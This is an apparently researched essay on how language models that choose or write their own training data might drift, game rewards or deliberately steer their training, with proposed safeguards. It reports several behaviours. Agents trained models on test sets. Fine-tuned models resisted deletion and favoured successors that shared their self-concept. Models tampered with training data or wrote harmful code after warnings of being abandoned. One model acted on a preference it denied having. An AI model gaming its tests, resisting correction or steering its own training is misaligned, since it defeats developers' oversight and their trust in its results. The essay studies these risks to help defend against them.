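SCOPE extends self-play to research questions, summaries, plans and other writing, where Python can't check the answer. It replaces the interpreter with documents that the solver doesn't see:

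1. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes a task.
2. A judge, which is a frozen copy of the starting model, checks that the task is about the article and names things clearly enough to look up.
3. The judge uses the article to write a list of criteria for a good answer.
4. The solver sees only the task. It searches for information and writes several answers.
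5. The judge marks each criterion as met or not. The share it marks as met is the answer's score.

The proposer's reward is highest when the average score is one half, as in R-Zero. An average score of one half is a weaker sign of a useful task than a pass rate of one half. If every answer meets the same half of the criteria, the average is exactly 0.5, but all the rewards are equal, so they give GRPO no information about which answer is better.

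Kwan and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared SCOPE with GRPO on about 9,000 curated prompts. The scores are averages over eight open-ended benchmarks, graded by a separate OpenAI model.

| Model | Before training | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

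The gate mattered here too. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B without it, the proposer gradually shifted to generic tasks that ignored the article but still produced middling scores. The first two rounds looked normal, but in the third the benchmark average fell to 37.4, slightly below the untrained model's.

The frozen judge can't change as the solver trains, but it needs good criteria. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the criteria, the average fell by 2.8 points because its lists often left out specific facts, so almost any answer on the right topic could satisfy them. Changing the grading model's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters moved the average by only 0.7 points. The article therefore helps mainly by supplying details that a vague answer won't contain.

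SCOPE ran for only three rounds, which is about when R-Zero peaked on a smaller model, so SCOPE's results could still decline in later rounds. The judge's weaknesses also persist throughout training because the judge is fixed. It tended to give longer answers higher scores, so SCOPE normally penalizes excessive length. Without that penalty, Qwen3-8B wrote longer and longer answers, cut back its reasoning to make room for them, and ended with a score of 32.8, well below where it had started.

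## Drift, gaming and deliberate steering

The proposer in *CompassPlay* earned its reward by renaming theorems it had just seen. An earlier video detector kept choosing indoor birthday parties because it had started with one. Nobody chose the direction training took in either case, but the causes differed, so a better reward might help the proposer but not the detector. A model can "steer" its training data in three senses, which call for different remedies.

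In drift, a selection rule favors some examples and produces an unintended bias. Drift requires only that the model's current state affect what it trains on next. Because the bias comes from the rule, it should appear in any group of examples that starts with a high loss or a low forecast, whatever their subject.

Gaming occurs when training rewards the model for choices that score well but teach it little. It requires a reward that depends on the model's choices and enough training for the model to learn which choices raise that reward. If developers change the reward, the choices should change too.

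In deliberate steering, a model chooses data because of how they will change its behavior. To do this, it must know that its choices affect its training, prefer some future behavior to others, and predict which data would produce that behavior. Its choices should therefore change if it learns that the data will train an unrelated model instead. A model that only drifts or games has no reason to choose differently in that case.

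### Gaming without foresight

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can make their own task easier. It calls an incentive present if some behavior would improve the learner's score, revealed if the learner would pick up that behavior given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does.

In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended solution is to predict 0 for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the intended predictions have an average loss of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises the loss on that number from 1 to 1.25 but removes the loss on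 the first, so the total falls to 1.25.

Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusts each prediction only for its effect on the current loss. Learners could fail badly when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This method compares learners after the benefit of an easier task has arrived, so it keeps those that happened to make their task easier. Something similar could happen if developers ran several self-paced training runs and kept the one with the best score.

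Agents have also gamed the choice of training data. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave AI agents ten hours on one GPU to improve a small model's score on a benchmark, and let them choose the training data. Some agents broke the rules by training the model on the test questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes a small preliminary experiment with the same setup but without the explicit prohibitions. One agent trained on the test set, and another inspected the test set and altered its training data to match. The agents were pursuing a score that the researchers had asked for, so we need not assume that they cared how the trained model would behave.

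### A model that calls safety exercises uninformative

Suppose a program like METIS selects problems by the model's own forecasts of how informative they will be. A tenth of the problems in the pool are safety exercises, in which the model should refuse a dangerous request or accept a correction. The model keeps rating these "not informative", so they make up only 1% of the problems it trains on.

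The ratings may be right, because GRPO learns nothing from exercises that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. If the model always gets them wrong, though, it would badly need some other training, such as supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Developers can check by generating several rollouts for each exercise in a random sample of the rejected ones. Only exercises that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong would show that the ratings are wrong.

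Drift could produce wrong ratings if a few early forecasts were too low and the program never tested them. Gaming would require the model to get more reward by giving low ratings. For example, if the developers had added a bonus for a high pass rate on the selected problems, the model would gain by rejecting whatever it tends to fail, including safety exercises. Under deliberate steering, the model would give the exercises low ratings because it expects them to change behavior that it prefers to keep. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

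| Experiment | Drift | Gaming | Deliberate steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the ratings of other neglected topics | Similar errors | Errors wherever the model often fails | Accurate ratings |
| Remove the bonus and continue training | Little change | Ratings recover | Little change |
| Tell the model that the ratings will select data for an unrelated model | Little change | Little change | Ratings rise |

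Checking other topics isn't enough, because models also seem to dislike some tasks for their content. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between pairs of questions and then answer the ones they chose. Their estimates imply that models would choose a question with a high risk of causing harm over an otherwise similar but safer one only about a third of the time. A model with this aversion might underrate safety exercises and rate everything else accurately, which would look like deliberate steering. It would still be drift, because the model would underrate those exercises whichever model the data were for, and without any expectation about its own training.

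The experiment with an unrelated model has weaknesses too. Any change in wording can change a model's ratings, so the experiment needs control prompts. A model that suspected it was being tested might also keep its ratings the same, so a change in the ratings would be more informative than no change.

### The argument for concern

The argument that a self-paced model might deliberately steer its training assumes that the model influences selection, that it has preferences about its future behavior, that it can predict how data will change it, and that nobody checks.

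There is strong evidence that models can influence training. They rate problems in METIS and write them in self-play, and agents can assemble whole datasets. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents set procedures for training a model, including choosing data sources, writing examples, and screening them for duplicates and leaked test questions. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the average score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.2 to 26.9. But these agents were training other, much smaller models. When a model shapes its own training, as in METIS or *Absolute Zero*, it can usually only rate problems that people wrote or propose tasks that a program checks.

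Preferences about future behavior are harder to establish. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes, but models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete them.

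Hao and Ho then asked the models to prepare training data for a successor. The data contained six groups of examples, each teaching a different idea of what "I" means, and the models could keep the groups equal or enlarge one. They enlarged the group that matched their own self-conception in 67% to 88% of responses, depending on which self-conception they had learned. Choosing at random among the seven options would give 14%.

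These were hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and the answers depended heavily on the options. Before the fine-tuning, the same five models chose a successor that follows its operator in 96% of responses to one question. Another question offered no option to defer to the operator, and in about 98% of responses the models chose a successor that kept their own preferences.

Some stated values seem stable. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six commercial models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred across all six models and persisted even in a run with more than 100 revisions. However, Stroganov measured the wording of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and the models' weights never changed.

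The most direct evidence on whether models can predict the effects of training data comes from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026). An automated search found 6,575 small training sets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in an unrelated way. For example, a model trained on one set of everyday questions and answers responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. In a test on 64 of the datasets, a frontier model had to pick from eight behaviors one that the dataset induced. It was right in 86% of trials, compared with 63% for machine-learning researchers and 50% for guessing.

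The 86% overstates how well the frontier model did. Only 57% of its answers matched the behavior that Ye and colleagues had targeted. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced, so always giving that answer would have scored higher than the researchers did. The frontier model was also predicting effects on a different model, which had only 1.7 billion parameters.

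A model that steers its own training has to predict its own future behavior. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that even capable models make measurable errors about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict their own behavior, but the training also changed that behavior, and a Llama model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training. Crude steering doesn't need precise predictions, though. For example, a model could reasonably expect that practice at refusing requests will make it refuse more often.

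Developers decide whether anybody checks, so the premise that nobody does is the easiest one for them to make false. METIS and the faster version of MAPR don't check the problems they pass over. According to Ye and colleagues, developers typically discover a dataset's side effects only after training, and often after release. But checks are available. PostTrainBench used a held-out test and a judge model that looked for cheating.

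### From preference to action

Even if all four premises hold, they only give the model a motive and an opportunity. It must also act on them.

Some models have interfered with their training when researchers gave them a reason to. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained eight small models by reinforcement learning on ordinary coding problems. They added background information to the prompt, such as a warning that developers might abandon a model that performed poorly. The training program ran the models' code, so harmful code could alter files.

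Given only background information and no hint about what to do, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote harmful code at least once in 74.4% of training runs. Two Qwen models that reasoned before answering wrote harmful code in 3.3% and 5.8% of runs. But when those two models worked as agents and found the same information in a file, their rates rose to 84.2% and 69.2%.

Fewer models tampered with training or test data. With the background information in the prompt, Llama did so in 92% of the relevant runs and Qwen3-14B in 8%, while the other six models never did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the risks they found typically need special conditions, and they wrote the prompts to supply a motive. In one case they tracked more closely, rewarding only correct code soon made harmful answers rare, because harmful code usually failed to solve the problem.

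Neither study shows that a preference about training led to an action. Hao and Ho asked about preferences but gave the models no way to act on them. Zhang and colleagues observed actions but did not test whether the models tampered with data to change what they would learn.

A model can also act on a preference that it denies having. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers added a signal associated with negative feeling to the internal activity of OLMo-2-32B and gave the model a tool that removed it. With the signal at full strength, the model used the tool on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random signals. It could use the tool and write that it had no personal experiences in the same turn. The model was responding to its current state, not to its training, but the result suggests that developers can't rule out a preference just by asking the model.

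### Random shares and quotas against drift

The simplest safeguard against drift is to fill a share of every batch at random. If 13 of the 256 problems in a METIS step were drawn from the rejected candidates, they would use about 5% of the training rollouts, and their results would show which forecasts were too low. However, random draws rarely include problems from small groups. If safety exercises made up 1% of the pool, the random draws would include one only about every eight steps.

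A coverage quota solves this by reserving places for each category. Somebody has to define the categories, and the program will use some rollouts on material the model has already mastered. If the model's ratings decide which examples fill the quota, the easiest safety exercises may take all the safety places, so it is better to draw at random within each category. A quota filled at random is also the most direct protection against deliberate steering, because the model's ratings can't affect it.

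### Outcomes and tests the model can't alter

Developers can guard against gaming by measuring difficulty from outcomes instead of relying on the model's own estimates. Doing this for every candidate takes a lot of compute. Generating eight rollouts for all 2,048 candidates in a METIS step would take 16,384 rollouts, eight times as many as training on the 256 selected problems. Estimating pass rates from past rollouts, as Zhu and colleagues do, takes much less compute but relies on older results. Researchers have also shown that models can be made to resist reinforcement learning by holding back, although *Exploration Hacking* reports that current frontier models do not pursue this on their own.

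The model must also be unable to change the problem pool, the reference answers or the tests. PostTrainBench gives a run that its judge flags for cheating the same score as the untrained model, which wastes up to ten hours of GPU time, worth about $30. The judge can miss cheating, and *BAITBENCH* points out that no list of forbidden cheats is complete. Running the model's code in an isolated environment (a sandbox) helps protect files, but Zhang and colleagues found several open-source training programs that don't use one. They also noted that code inside a sandbox can still disrupt training by exhausting memory or disk space.

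Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which runs several learners in parallel and rotates them through separate copies of the environment so that no learner benefits later from changes it has made. It removed the problem in their simple tests but worked poorly in a simulation of news recommendation.

### Progress in a model that never trained

Held-out tests can also mislead, because scores vary by chance. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same evaluations on a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B and on copies trained for three rounds. Any apparent change in the frozen copy is measurement error. The rate of these false changes is the measured null, and a trained model's rate of change has to exceed it to count as real.

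One common statistic is the share of problems a model never solved before training that it solves at least once afterward. By this measure, the frozen model "learned" to solve 7 of 25 AIME problems, a rate of 0.280, with 128 attempts per problem in each evaluation. Luck easily explains this result, since a problem with a true pass rate of 1% has a 28% chance of producing no correct answer in 128 attempts and a 72% chance of producing at least one in the next 128. Requiring two correct answers brought the rate to zero in that comparison, but the rate was still 0.058 over 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model.

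Xu and colleagues therefore tested each problem separately against 1,408 attempts by the untrained model. On the 22 problems it had solved at most five times, training on a stronger model's solutions detectably improved results on 8 to 11, depending on the run, while self-training did so on at most two. For the ten problems the untrained model had never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

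The comparison also showed losses that average accuracy had hidden. On 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, two forms of self-training left the model failing 106 and 88 problems it had previously solved, compared with about 8 for the frozen model. The model that lost 106 had trained on its own correct answers, and its average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points. In a run that used majority votes as rewards, the share of votes that were correct rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between two updates, while the share of test answers cut off for running too long rose from 47% to 96%.

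These controls cost little compared with a large training run. Evaluating the frozen model properly cost $27, and checking the results with additional random seeds cost $282. Three of the seven controls only reanalyzed existing data and cost nothing. Four baseline evaluations were too few for a reliable null in this study, and the estimate became stable only at nine.

A measured null can reveal damage from drift, gaming or deliberate steering, but it can't identify which of them caused the damage or detect damage to abilities that the tests don't cover. Xu and colleagues studied only one model family and three short rounds of training, so longer self-training could have different effects.

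### Does selection have to come from outside?

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can't reliably select its own training data. They say the selection criterion must lie outside the model, depend on the consequences of its actions, and be hard or self-defeating to manipulate. They don't think a second model is a good enough judge, because the two models may end up cooperating to get reward.

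Their own system has Qwen2.5-7B write code inside a simulated computer network. Only attempts that free up storage space enter the next training set, which excludes code that merely looks plausible. In separate test runs, the share of space the model freed rose from 0.03 before training to 0.11 after one round and 0.17 after twelve.

Dodgson and colleagues chose storage space as a target and prompted the model to pursue it, although they say their design makes it impossible to optimize a proxy. External selection can also cause drift. The team wanted to see how long the model would take to unlearn its trained refusal to write potentially destructive code, and a filter that only measures storage does not preserve that refusal.

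Defenders of self-judgment can reply that developers can check a model's judgment against results, as METIS does by scoring forecasts against graded rollouts. This largely meets the demand for an external criterion, but only on the problems the program selects.
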